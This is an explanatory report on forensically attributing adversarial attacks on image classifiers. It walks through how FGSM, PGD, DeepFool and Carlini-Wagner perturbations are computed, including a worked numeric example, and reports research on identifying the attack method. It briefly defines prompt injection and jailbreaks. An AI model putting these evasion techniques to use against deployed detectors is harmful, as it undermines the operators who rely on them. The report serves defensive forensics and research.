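# Forensic attribution of adversarial attacks: what an attack can and cannot reveal about the attacker

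## What does it mean to attribute an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system err by giving it an input altered for that purpose. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on Tesla's Autopilot, on the speech recognition in Amazon's Alexa and on Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Dotter, Xie and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021).

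Attributing an adversarial attack means using what it leaves behind to infer how the attacker made it, what tools they used, or which person or group was responsible. These are very different claims, and evidence that identifies the algorithm used to alter an image may not identify the group responsible. Attackers can alter the inputs to a trained model or corrupt the data on which it trains. This report covers altered inputs, which are the subject of most attribution research.

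### Adversarial examples and the pattern a method leaves

The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. If x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the perturbation, the adversarial example is x′ = x + δ. An attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed has to keep δ small. Researchers write this limit as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is a measure of the perturbation's size and ε is the attacker's budget.

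Two measures are common. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is the straight-line distance between the two images. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel. With an L2 budget, the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly, while with an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao et al., 2022) also separates untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

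The easiest method to follow by hand is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It uses the gradient of the model's loss: a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error grows as that pixel's value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error:

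δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters and y is the correct label.

Suppose a linear model takes an image of three pixels with values between 0 and 1 and computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.4. It outputs "A" if the score is above zero and "B" if it is below. For the image (0.60, 0.30, 0.50), the score is 1.20 − 0.90 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15, so the model outputs A, which is correct. To push the score down, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the pixel with the negative weight. If each pixel changes by ε = 0.05, the score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 0.275, to −0.125, and the model outputs B.

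Suppose the attacker instead uses DeepFool, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the model's answer. For a linear model, the solution is to project the image onto the nearest boundary between classes (*DeepFool*, 2015), so each pixel moves in proportion to its weight.

| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Change under FGSM | Change under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
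| 2 | 0.30 | −3 | +0.050 | +0.034 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.006 |
| New score | | | −0.125 | 0 (a slight overshoot crosses the boundary) |

An investigator with both the original and the altered image could learn a good deal from these columns about how the attack was made, but nothing about who made it. Three changes of exactly equal size suggest FGSM, and their size, 0.05, is the attacker's ε. Their signs are the opposite of the weights' signs, which is a clue to the model the attacker used for the calculation.

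In real cases, the investigator usually has only the altered image, and must either estimate the perturbation or look for its statistical traces. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes clipping pixel values to the valid range, which prevents pixels already close to black or white from moving the full distance. One name can also cover several patterns. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) includes a relative of FGSM that scales the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs, so the steps are no longer equal. In a model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an FGSM step shifts the score by εmn, so a large image needs only a tiny ε. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

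Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step, usually with a smaller step size α, and after each step brings the image back inside the allowed set if it has strayed out:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the model's error, projecting the result back into the allowed range after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The resulting perturbations were about equally damaging to the model but far apart, at nearly right angles to one another. Two runs of the same method on the same image can therefore produce almost unrelated pixel patterns. A signature, meaning a regularity in perturbations that differs between methods or between models, must then be a statistical property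 rather than a fixed pixel pattern.

The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to find a perturbation with low distortion. *AuxBlocks* (2019) lists versions for L2, L∞ and L0 (the number of changed pixels), and notes that the attack takes much more computation than FGSM. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool both aim for very small changes tailored to the individual image, so one would expect investigators to confuse them, and *PRAT* (2023), a study of attack identification, reports this confusion. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a model on many different images, so the same pattern recurs across attacked images. The boundary attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and takes a random walk along the boundary between classes, shrinking the perturbation as it goes.

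### Source model and target model

These methods require different levels of access. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner use gradients, which the attacker can compute only with access to a model's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the internals of the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs. The attacker can then either query the target repeatedly, as the boundary attack does, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

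It often does. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one network that read handwritten digits and tried them on another, trained differently, which got 40.9% of them wrong. So there may be two models in a case: the target model, which the attacker wants to fool, and the source model, on which the attacker computed the perturbation. In a white-box attack they are the same. (The term "victim model" appears in the literature too, and it can mean either.)

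An adversarial perturbation carries traces of the source model used to create it. An investigator may correctly conclude that the attacker worked on a ResNet50, a widely available image classifier, without knowing whether the attacker ever had access to the internals of the target system.

### The levels of attribution

Attributing an attack at the level of method means claiming that a particular algorithm computed the perturbation. To support this claim, the investigator compares the altered input with a reference collection of inputs that they have attacked using known methods. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can work, and Dotter and colleagues found the same on small images.

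Settings are the choices the attacker made in running the algorithm, such as the budget ε, the norm, the step size and number of steps in PGD, and how far DeepFool overshoots the boundary. Most settings are meaningful only within one algorithm, so the investigator has to identify the algorithm first and then needs reference examples across a range of settings. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) estimate a setting as a weighted average of the values used to train their classifier. They acknowledge that the estimates therefore cannot fall outside the range of those values.

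To identify the source model, the investigator needs reference attacks computed on each candidate. Dotter and colleagues used three well-known designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. The investigator can only choose among the candidates collected, which would not include a private model.

The method, settings and source model describe a computation that anyone with the same software can repeat. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents FGSM as a ready-made function to which the user supplies ε. A correct attribution at these levels identifies a tool and a way of using it, and many people may use the same tool in the same way.

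An attacker profile describes an attacker without naming them. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) divide it into three components: knowledge (what the attacker believes the target model computes), capability (which changes the attacker can make) and objective (what the attacker is trying to achieve). Their procedure for inferring a profile requires the observed attacks, the unaltered inputs behind them and an assumption about the general mathematical form of the attacker. Even so, they prove for linear models that attackers with different profiles can produce exactly the same attack. A defender can therefore infer only a set of possible attackers from an attack alone.

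The last level is the actor, meaning the person, group or state responsible for the attack. Dotter and colleagues treat the technical traces of an attack as one indicator alongside intent, infrastructure and the other evidence security analysts use to tie an incident to a threat group. The pixels alone do not identify the actor, so an investigator needs records from outside the input, such as accounts and network logs, and some prior knowledge of how the suspects work.

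### Detection and feature attribution

Attribution requires detection, which means establishing that an input is adversarial. Dotter and colleagues assume that detection has already happened. Gong and colleagues consider detection easier than reverse engineering, because it may need only a rough measure of the distance between normal and attacked inputs, whereas reverse engineering has to recover the details of the perturbation. Goebel and colleagues use one network for both detection and attribution, with a class for untampered images alongside the classes for attacks. When the two steps are separate, a false alarm in detection leads to a false attribution, because a classifier that can choose only among attack methods will assign a normal image to one of them.

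"Attribution" has a different meaning in "feature attribution", which explains a model's output by marking the parts of the input that contributed most to it. GradCAM, a common tool for this, highlights regions of an image. Gong and colleagues use it to check whether their reconstructed perturbation shifts the highlighted regions as the real one did, so both meanings can appear in a single paper.

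### Where the subject came from

Dotter and colleagues place their work in two older lines of research, the attribution of computer intrusions and the fingerprinting of image generators. In 2003 Wheeler and Larsen published a taxonomy of techniques for attributing intrusions, and in 2015 Rid and Buchanan published a model of how analysts should reach their judgements. In 2019 Yu, Davis and Fritz found that generative adversarial networks, then a leading way to synthesise images, leave traces that can be used to identify which network produced an image.

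In July 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) brought these interests together in a solicitation notice, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020). It invited proposals for techniques that recover the "toolchain" behind an attack, meaning the tools and processes used to create it. The notice covered falsified images, video, audio and text as well as attacks on machine-learning models. DARPA claimed only that knowing the tools might help to identify an adversary.

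RED had two phases. Researchers would first produce algorithms to identify toolchains, then build databases of toolchains large enough to support attribution and defence. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA also wanted methods that need little prior knowledge of a toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks, group attacks into families automatically and handle internet-scale data. These were long-term hopes, and Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reports that for this first effort DARPA asked for approaches that generalise broadly and for roadmaps towards the other capabilities.

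Route Fifty also reports how DARPA reasons about attackers. A slightly modified public tool would suggest someone with enough skill to modify it, and an attack unlike any known tool might come from a highly skilled adversary with significant resources. This reasoning could plausibly help profile an attacker, but it is weak evidence of who the attacker is. Guitton and Korzak argued in 2013, about cyber attacks in general, that sophistication does not necessarily point to a particular actor.

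RED's budget and schedule were modest for these aims. It was part of a DARPA program for quick, risky studies. Under the *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019), DARPA limited each award to $1 million, expected the two phases to take no more than 18 months in total, and planned no follow-on acquisitions. One award, of $971,000, went to a team from the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University. In *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*, Herd describes a two-year project to identify the origin and sophistication of attacks.

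A Pentagon testing office still listed the programme in May 2022, in DOT&E's *RED* (2022). The agency's own web page, DARPA's *RED*, describes the aims but gives no results. No final report appears to be public, so it is hard to say whether anyone built the databases.

The name "reverse engineering of deceptions" (RED) has lasted longer as a label for a research topic. Gong and colleagues gave it a narrower technical meaning: recovering the perturbation and the attacker's aim from an adversarial example. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a hundred-page monograph, covers work on adversarial examples and generated images. Choi and colleagues still present their 2026 results as a contribution to RED.

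## Why treat an adversarial input as evidence about the attacker?

Researchers have given five reasons for studying an adversarial input after an attack. Defences keep failing, so defenders should learn what they can from the attacks that get through. Knowing the attack method may help a defender choose a countermeasure, a repeated signature may link separate incidents, and the method may show how skilled the attacker is. Finally, attackers who expect investigators to identify them may hold back. The level of attribution needed depends on the reason. A defender can choose a countermeasure without knowing who the attacker is, but punishing an attacker requires identifying them.

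### Defences keep failing

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences merely hid the gradient, so standard attacks had no useful direction in which to change the pixels, but damaging inputs still existed and other techniques could find them. According to Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, it remains unclear whether a complete defence would require too much computation or is impossible in theory.

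*PRAT* adds that defences generally take a lot of computation and make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. It proposes leaving the model unchanged, identifying the attack method and what it implies about the attacker's abilities, and responding with countermeasures outside deep learning.

However, the failure of defences does not show that attribution will succeed. An attribution classifier is usually a neural network too, and attackers can fool it. Dotter and colleagues concede that an attacker who obtained their attribution model could design examples to defeat it. Attackers do have less chance to probe an attribution classifier than a defence, because investigators can run it later on stored inputs.

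A broken defence may also be worth keeping. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common in practice. Most recorded breaks are the work of specialists who set out to defeat the defences, so the record may overstate how often defences fail against other attackers.

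### Knowing the method helps to choose a defence

Dotter and colleagues suggest that recovering the process behind an attack could lead to better defences. They do not test this, but it might work through adversarial training, the most common defence, in which the defender adds adversarial examples to the model's training data. The defender has to decide which methods and budgets to include, and knowing which ones attackers are using would help.

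Identifying the attack method can also help a defender choose a countermeasure outside the model. An attacker who used a query-based method, such as the boundary attack, probably sent some model a long series of similar inputs. If that model was the target, its operator can look for the series in the query records and limit how many queries one account can send. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has early layers meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on repeated queries.

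For these purposes the defender needs to know only the attack method, and sometimes its settings. The main weakness of defences based on the method is that attackers can switch to another. *PRAT* notes that many defences stop working when the attacker changes strategy, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Retraining a model against FGSM images, for example, may not help against later DeepFool images. Limiting queries holds up better because it hampers every method that queries the target, though an attacker can still work on a substitute model. The defender would need an attacker profile to tailor a defence to what the attacker knows and wants.

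### Repeated signatures link separate incidents

Dotter and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the attack method and the source model together, and they suggest this could help characterise adversaries who keep using the same combination. An investigator might then treat several incidents as one campaign, even if they couldn't name the attacker.

Investigators of ordinary computer intrusions already treat an attack as evidence about the attacker. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* compares intruders who reuse their tools to a burglar who breaks into every house by the same method. Reuse saves effort and requires no retraining, but it lets an investigator who discovers one operation find the others. After the security company Kaspersky exposed a group it called Equation, probably part of the US National Security Agency, investigators spotted the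 group's code in important targets worldwide. By contrast, the operators of a spying toolkit called Project Sauron used different infrastructure and techniques for each target, and escaped public detection for at least five years.

Equation's code was its own, but many attackers can produce the same kind of perturbation with the same public software. The value of a match therefore depends on how rare the attacker's combination of method, settings and source model is. Suppose an attacker always uses the same combination, a fraction p of other attackers use it too, and the classifier makes no mistakes. Two attacks by this attacker will always match, while an attack by someone else will match with probability p. A match is therefore 1/p times as probable if one attacker was responsible as if two were, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

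If half of all attackers run PGD with the same settings on the same ResNet50, a match only doubles the odds that two incidents share an attacker. If one attacker in a thousand uses that combination, a match multiplies the odds by 1,000. To estimate how common a combination is, investigators would need a large collection of attacks from real incidents, not examples that researchers made themselves.

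Attackers may also vary their signatures on purpose. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, who says that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that can create "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks", rather than computing an adversarial example. If he is right, signatures will often fail to link the incidents of attackers who can afford such a tool, though they will still link those of other attackers.

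### The method shows the attacker's skill and resources

Dotter and colleagues also hope that attribution will help determine how sophisticated attackers are and what resources they have, including when an attack does not fit any public tool. DARPA reasoned similarly when it set up RED. This is a claim about the attacker profile, but people often stretch it into a claim about the actor. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, for example, says that the sophistication of the 2016 intrusion into the US Democratic National Committee's servers suggested foreign intelligence involvement rather than ordinary hacktivism.

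Public attack libraries weaken the inference from an adversarial example to its attacker. Dotter and colleagues generated their own attacks with modified code from CleverHans, and plan to use Foolbox, another open-source library. Nicholson and Emanuele likewise aim to train classifiers on attacks generated with existing software. Such classifiers therefore learn to recognise methods that anyone can download. The Carlini-Wagner attack is mathematically elaborate, but finding its signature may show only that the attacker installed a library and had the computing power to run it. An attack that matches nothing in the reference collection could be an expert's invention or a public method that the researchers left out.

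A simple method does not show that the attacker lacks skill. The Belfer Center paper argues that capable groups have good reason to use the least sophisticated tool that will do the job. Public tools save time and money and make it harder for investigators to identify the user. One of the Equation group's most advanced components survived in the firmware of hard drives even after the owner wiped them, and researchers believe the group used it only five times.

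An investigator who judged skill by the complexity of the algorithm would have underrated two of the top three teams in MLSEC, a 2021 contest. Teams had to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal information, past a detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied only on their expertise in the field. The winners submitted their solution last, so keeping their query count low may have taken a lot of time.

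The Belfer Center paper judges intruders' sophistication not only by their tools but also by how fast they work, how many basic mistakes they make and how ambitious their mission is. Investigators can learn about mistakes from sources such as log files, but an altered image on its own records almost nothing about speed, mistakes or ambition.

Guitton and Korzak (2013) object in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that even a sound judgement of an attacker's skill may not reveal who the attacker is. In a later talk, *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Guitton (2017) lists sophistication among the misleading criteria for state sponsorship, along with the scale of the attack and who benefits from it.

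Accounts of an attack's sophistication can also be unreliable, because victims would rather praise the intruder than admit to weak security. The Belfer Center paper gives the example of TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company that called one of its 2015 breaches "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating the company's breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The hackers had used SQL injection, an old technique that basic security measures block.

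The argument still supports a weak lower bound on the attacker's skill. If investigators can rule out every public tool, the attacker probably had the skill to build something new, or access to someone who did. If they find that the attacker used a public tool, they learn very little about the attacker's skill.

### The prospect of identification deters attackers

Nicholson and Emanuele argue that if defenders could reverse engineer attacks, the threat of attribution might deter people from using adversarial examples at all. Dotter and colleagues similarly say that attributing cyber attacks in general can lead to political sanctions or legal proceedings, and cite European Union measures from 2020.

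This argument works only if the investigator can identify who carried out the attack. Sanctions and prosecutions fall on people, organisations and states, so an attacker has no reason to fear an investigator who can say only that the perturbation came from PGD.

A victim who can name the attacker may still do better to keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses a game-theoretic model to work out when a victim should tolerate an attack and when it should publicly name the culprit. In the model, the victim's best choice depends on how vulnerable the attacker is, how much the victim knows and what each side stands to gain or lose. In practice, the victim has to ask whether it can attribute the attack to a specific perpetrator and whether it has a viable punishment.

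A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the victim's knowledge matters. Let q be the probability that the victim has the right culprit, B the benefit of a correct accusation and C the harm from a false one. Accusing someone is worthwhile only if qB > (1 − q)C, which means q > C/(B + C). If a false accusation does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the victim has to be more than 75% sure. Learning that the attacker used a widely available algorithm will hardly raise q.

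Other evidence can raise q but may still fall short of what deterrence requires. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* explains that victims can often trace a cyber attack to an area, but find it much harder to establish whether the hackers were working for their government. In *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, Sakellariadis argues that knowing who was responsible is not enough by itself to deter cyberattacks. He says states are reluctant to rely on punishment partly because attribution analysis takes so long and has to establish so much.

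Deterrence may still work on some attackers. The Belfer Center paper suggests that better detection and attribution would make operations look riskier, and perhaps much less attractive to weaker states and non-state groups. But that deterrent effect comes from a whole investigation, to which an attack's signature might contribute one clue.

### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

All five arguments depend on attackers using adversarial examples in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

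Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and could not find any real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or relied on gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks attackers had known for decades.

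This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody computes perturbations. The sample consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page the detector confidently misclassified. The researchers also examined only a small part of the sample closely. Their own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

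There are also practical reasons to expect such attacks to be rare. Some machine-learning systems are invisible to the people they are used to assess, so an attacker may get no usable feedback or may not know that a model was involved. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, found that the kinds of attack researchers study do apply to AI used in industry, but that researchers often assume attackers have information that is rarely available in practice.

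*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see the detector's gradients, the system is not designed to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. It repeats the earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but adds no new count of incidents.

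The search of the incident database took place in 2022, when few products based on large language models were in public use. It therefore doesn't show how common prompt injections and jailbreaks are in 2025 and 2026, or what share of adversarial inputs they make up. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a language model will read, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. People can write both in ordinary language, without computing anything. These attacks may still contain clues, such as reused wording, but a classifier trained on image perturbations would not help find them.

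### What survives if only the method is known

The deterrence argument fails if investigators can identify only the attack method, because they have nobody to punish. The argument from skill applies only in the rare cases where they can rule out public tools. Investigators can still link incidents when the combination of method, settings and source model is unusual, and such a link gives them a reason to compare accounts and network records.

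The strongest case is for using the attack method to choose a defence, particularly when the method involves something the operator can check or restrict, such as repeated queries. The failure of defences also supports this use, but it doesn't show that the chosen defence will work.

Identifying methods would also help answer whether real attackers compute gradients, a question Apruzzese and colleagues could not settle. They suggest that attackers may be doing so without anyone being able to prove it, and they endorse research on the forensics of adversarial examples. A company that could reliably recognise computed perturbations among the inputs that fooled its systems could count them, compare them with simpler tricks and spend its security budget accordingly, without learning who sent them.

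## How well can the attack method be identified from the input?

In experiments published between 2021 and 2023, researchers trained classifiers to identify the attack method behind an altered image. The classifiers beat random guessing, with overall accuracy ranging from 50% to almost 100%. They did best when they were given the exact perturbation, which an investigator rarely has, or when the attacker had changed the image a lot. They did worst with small perturbations and with methods that look for the smallest possible change. Almost all the experiments were closed-set tests, meaning every attack belonged to a class in the training data.

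### How researchers train the classifier

The researchers run each attack method on a public collection of images and one or more source models, so they know which method produced each altered image. Dotter and colleagues, and Nicholson and Emanuele, kept only the attacks that fooled the source model, since failed attacks are of little concern in practice.

Next, they try to isolate the perturbation. If they have the original image x, they subtract it from the altered image x′ to get δ = x′ − x. If they don't, they estimate the original as x̂ and use x′ − x̂ instead. Some studies skip this step and give the classifier the altered image itself.

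The third step is to compute features, which are measurements that help distinguish the methods. The researchers then train a classifier, usually a neural network, to predict the method from the features, and test it on images not used in training. They report its accuracy, often with a confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each method for each of the others.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of classes. With k equally common classes, random guessing is right 1/k of the time. An accuracy of 60% is less than twice chance with three classes, but about ten times chance with 17.

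### Estimating the perturbation without the original

A perturbation is usually much weaker than the picture that contains it, so a classifier that receives only the altered image has to detect a faint pattern among strong and varied content. Nicholson and Emanuele measured how much this reduces accuracy. They used FGSM, PGD with an L∞ budget, PGD with an L2 budget, the square attack (a black-box method that searches at random for damaging changes) and a patch attack, which places a conspicuous pattern in one part of the image. They ran the first four with four budgets each, so there were 17 classes including the patch attack.

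A ResNet50 trained to recognise the attack class was right 99.4% of the time with the true perturbations. With the altered images, its accuracy averaged 54.8% over four training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 16 percentage points.

JPEG compression can be used to estimate the perturbation because it discards fine detail. Compressing and decompressing an altered image removes much of the perturbation. Subtracting the result from the altered image leaves an estimate of the perturbation, mixed with some of the picture's own detail. A classifier trained on these estimates reached 85.05% accuracy. Compressed sensing, a more elaborate technique that rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels, gave only 55.4%, about the same as using the altered image directly.

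Souri and colleagues trained a network to make the estimate. It takes the altered image and produces a cleaned version, and a second network receives the difference between the two, together with the altered image, and identifies the method. They trained both networks at once to minimise a weighted sum of four errors:

L = L(method) + 0.01 L(pixels) + 0.1 L(features) + L(label)

The first term measures errors in identifying the attack method. The second and third measure how far the cleaned image is from the original, in pixels and in the features that another network extracts. The last penalises a cleaned image if an image classifier labels it differently from the original.

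The tests used two image datasets, CIFAR-10, which has tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and Tiny ImageNet, which has larger pictures of 200 kinds. The six classes were PGD, DeepFool, an adversarial patch, the L2 and L∞ versions of Carlini-Wagner, and unaltered images.

| Experiment | Altered image only | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele, 17 classes | 54.8% | 85.1% (JPEG) | 99.4% |
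| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 6 classes | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, 6 classes | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |

Estimating the perturbation also reduced false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the classifier given only the images correctly identified 12% of the unaltered ones and labelled the rest as attacks. With the estimated perturbation, it correctly identified all the unaltered images.

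However, a high score does not prove that the estimate is accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, Souri and colleagues identified DeepFool more often from the estimate (75.3%) than from the true perturbation (64.0%). The training rewarded the first network for making the method easy to recognise, so its output may contain clues that were not in the perturbation. This doesn't matter if the investigator only wants to identify the method, but the output may be a poor record of what the attacker changed.

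Gong and colleagues tried to recover the perturbation itself rather than classify attack methods. They first trained a denoising network just to make each altered image as close as possible to its original. The target model gave the denoised image the same label as the original in only 42.8% of cases, so a small pixel error did not guarantee that denoising had removed the attack's effect.

They therefore added two penalties, one for when the denoised image and the original get different labels, and one for when adding the estimated perturbation back to the original does not reproduce the attack's label. They also trained the network on transformed copies of the images. The combined method consistently beat plain denoising on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard bundle of strong attacks).

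### When recovery can be proved

Without further assumptions, none of these techniques guarantees a correct estimate, because many pairs of original and perturbation add up to the same altered image. *Reverse Engineering ℓₚ attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022) derives conditions under which an investigator can recover both the original and the type of attack.

They distinguish attacks by their norm: L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 or L∞. In the earlier linear model with weights 2, −3 and 0.5, an L1 attack with budget ε puts the whole change on the most influential pixel, giving (0, +ε, 0). An L2 attack spreads the change in proportion to the weights, as DeepFool does, and an L∞ attack changes every pixel by the same amount, as FGSM does.

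The method requires two collections, called dictionaries. The first, Dₛ, contains unaltered training images, with one block for each class of image. The second, Dₐ, contains perturbations computed on training images, with one block for each combination of image class and attack type. The investigator looks for coefficients cₛ and cₐ that rebuild the altered image from the two:

x′ = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ

Many coefficients satisfy this equation. Thaker and colleagues choose the ones that minimise

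Σᵢ ‖cₛ[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖cₐ[i][j]‖₂

where each term is the L2 norm of the coefficients on one block. Minimising this sum favours solutions that draw on few blocks. Ideally, only one image block and one attack block keep coefficients other than zero. The image block then gives the true class, the attack block gives the type of attack, and Dₛcₛ is the original image.

The guarantee requires, roughly, that each block of the dictionaries cover its own kind of image or perturbation densely enough, and that the blocks point in sufficiently different directions. A new perturbation must also be a combination of perturbations already in the dictionary. This last condition is justified by the behavior of ReLU networks, a common type, which are linear within each of many regions of the space of possible images. Inside one region, the gradient at a new image is a combination of the gradients at training images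 of the same class, provided the region contains some. The argument is most direct for L2 attacks, whose perturbations are rescaled gradients, and less direct for L∞ attacks, which keep only the gradient's signs.

The experiments used handwritten digits and photographs of faces. Face images suit the method because pictures of one person lie close to a simple linear space. Varied photographs of everyday objects are less likely to meet its assumptions. Successful recovery identifies the attack's norm but not its algorithm, so FGSM and PGD with an L∞ budget would count as the same type.

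### Raw pixels, filters and learned signatures

Goebel and colleagues compared the raw image with two kinds of feature from image forensics. Neither requires an estimate of the original.

To compute the Laplacian residual, a filter replaces each pixel with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times its own value. The result is zero in a uniform area. If a pixel has the value 101 and all its neighbours have the value 100, the result is 800 − 808 = −8, so even a change of one level stands out.

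The other is pixel co-occurrence, which counts how often each pair of values appears side by side:

C(i, j) = the number of places where a pixel of value i has a pixel of value j next to it

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the counts lie near the diagonal of the table, where i and j are close. A perturbation spreads these counts out. The researchers made separate tables for horizontal and vertical pairs in each of the three colour channels. The tables record which values occur together but not where in the image.

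The attacks were FGSM and PGD with different settings, computed on ResNet50 and VGG16 from ImageNet photographs. Together with unaltered images, these made up 13 classes. In the results below, the last row shows accuracy and the others show mean average precision, a related score that also runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Raw image | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or unaltered | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.970 |
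| Unaltered, FGSM or PGD | 0.919 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Unaltered, ResNet50 or VGG16 as source | 0.925 | 0.834 | 0.865 |
| Method and source model together | 0.907 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| All 13 classes | 0.928 | 0.766 | 0.835 |

Goebel and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence tended to do best across all tasks, but the raw image did best on three of the five. Co-occurrence did best at identifying the attack method alone. It was worse at identifying the source model, probably because it discards pixel positions, which contain clues to the model. With co-occurrence features, the classifier attributed 74.6% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet50, although it identified the method and the setting correctly.

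Classifying from the raw image worked much better here than in the two studies that compared it with estimated perturbations, perhaps partly because the classifier had only two methods to separate. It also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Nicholson and Emanuele trained theirs from scratch.

*PRAT* replaces fixed filters with a network that learns to extract an approximate signature of the attack from the altered image, combining local detail with patterns across the whole image. A classifier then identifies the method from the signature. The study used over 180,000 altered images, made with 13 attacks and using ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3 as source models. The system identified the attack 80.14% of the time, compared with 73.20% for the best ordinary image classifier and about 8% for random guessing.

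The set of attacks inflates this score. Four of the 13 are blurring, noise or contrast changes, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. If the system recognised all four perfectly and every class was the same size, it would have needed only 71% accuracy on the other nine to reach its overall score. The same calculation gives 61% for the ordinary classifier, so the extractor's advantage would be larger on the harder attacks than overall.

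### Which methods are hardest to tell apart?

Small, efficient perturbations cause most of the errors. In *PRAT*, the system most often confused DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, three gradient-based methods that produce nearly invisible changes. The boundary attack was also difficult to identify, because its random walk does not always leave a specific pattern. Universal perturbations were easier because they have a recognisable pattern. The limit on perturbation size (ε) mattered even for FGSM, the simplest method. The system recognised 74.9% of FGSM attacks with an ε of 2 pixel levels and 94.5% with an ε of 16.

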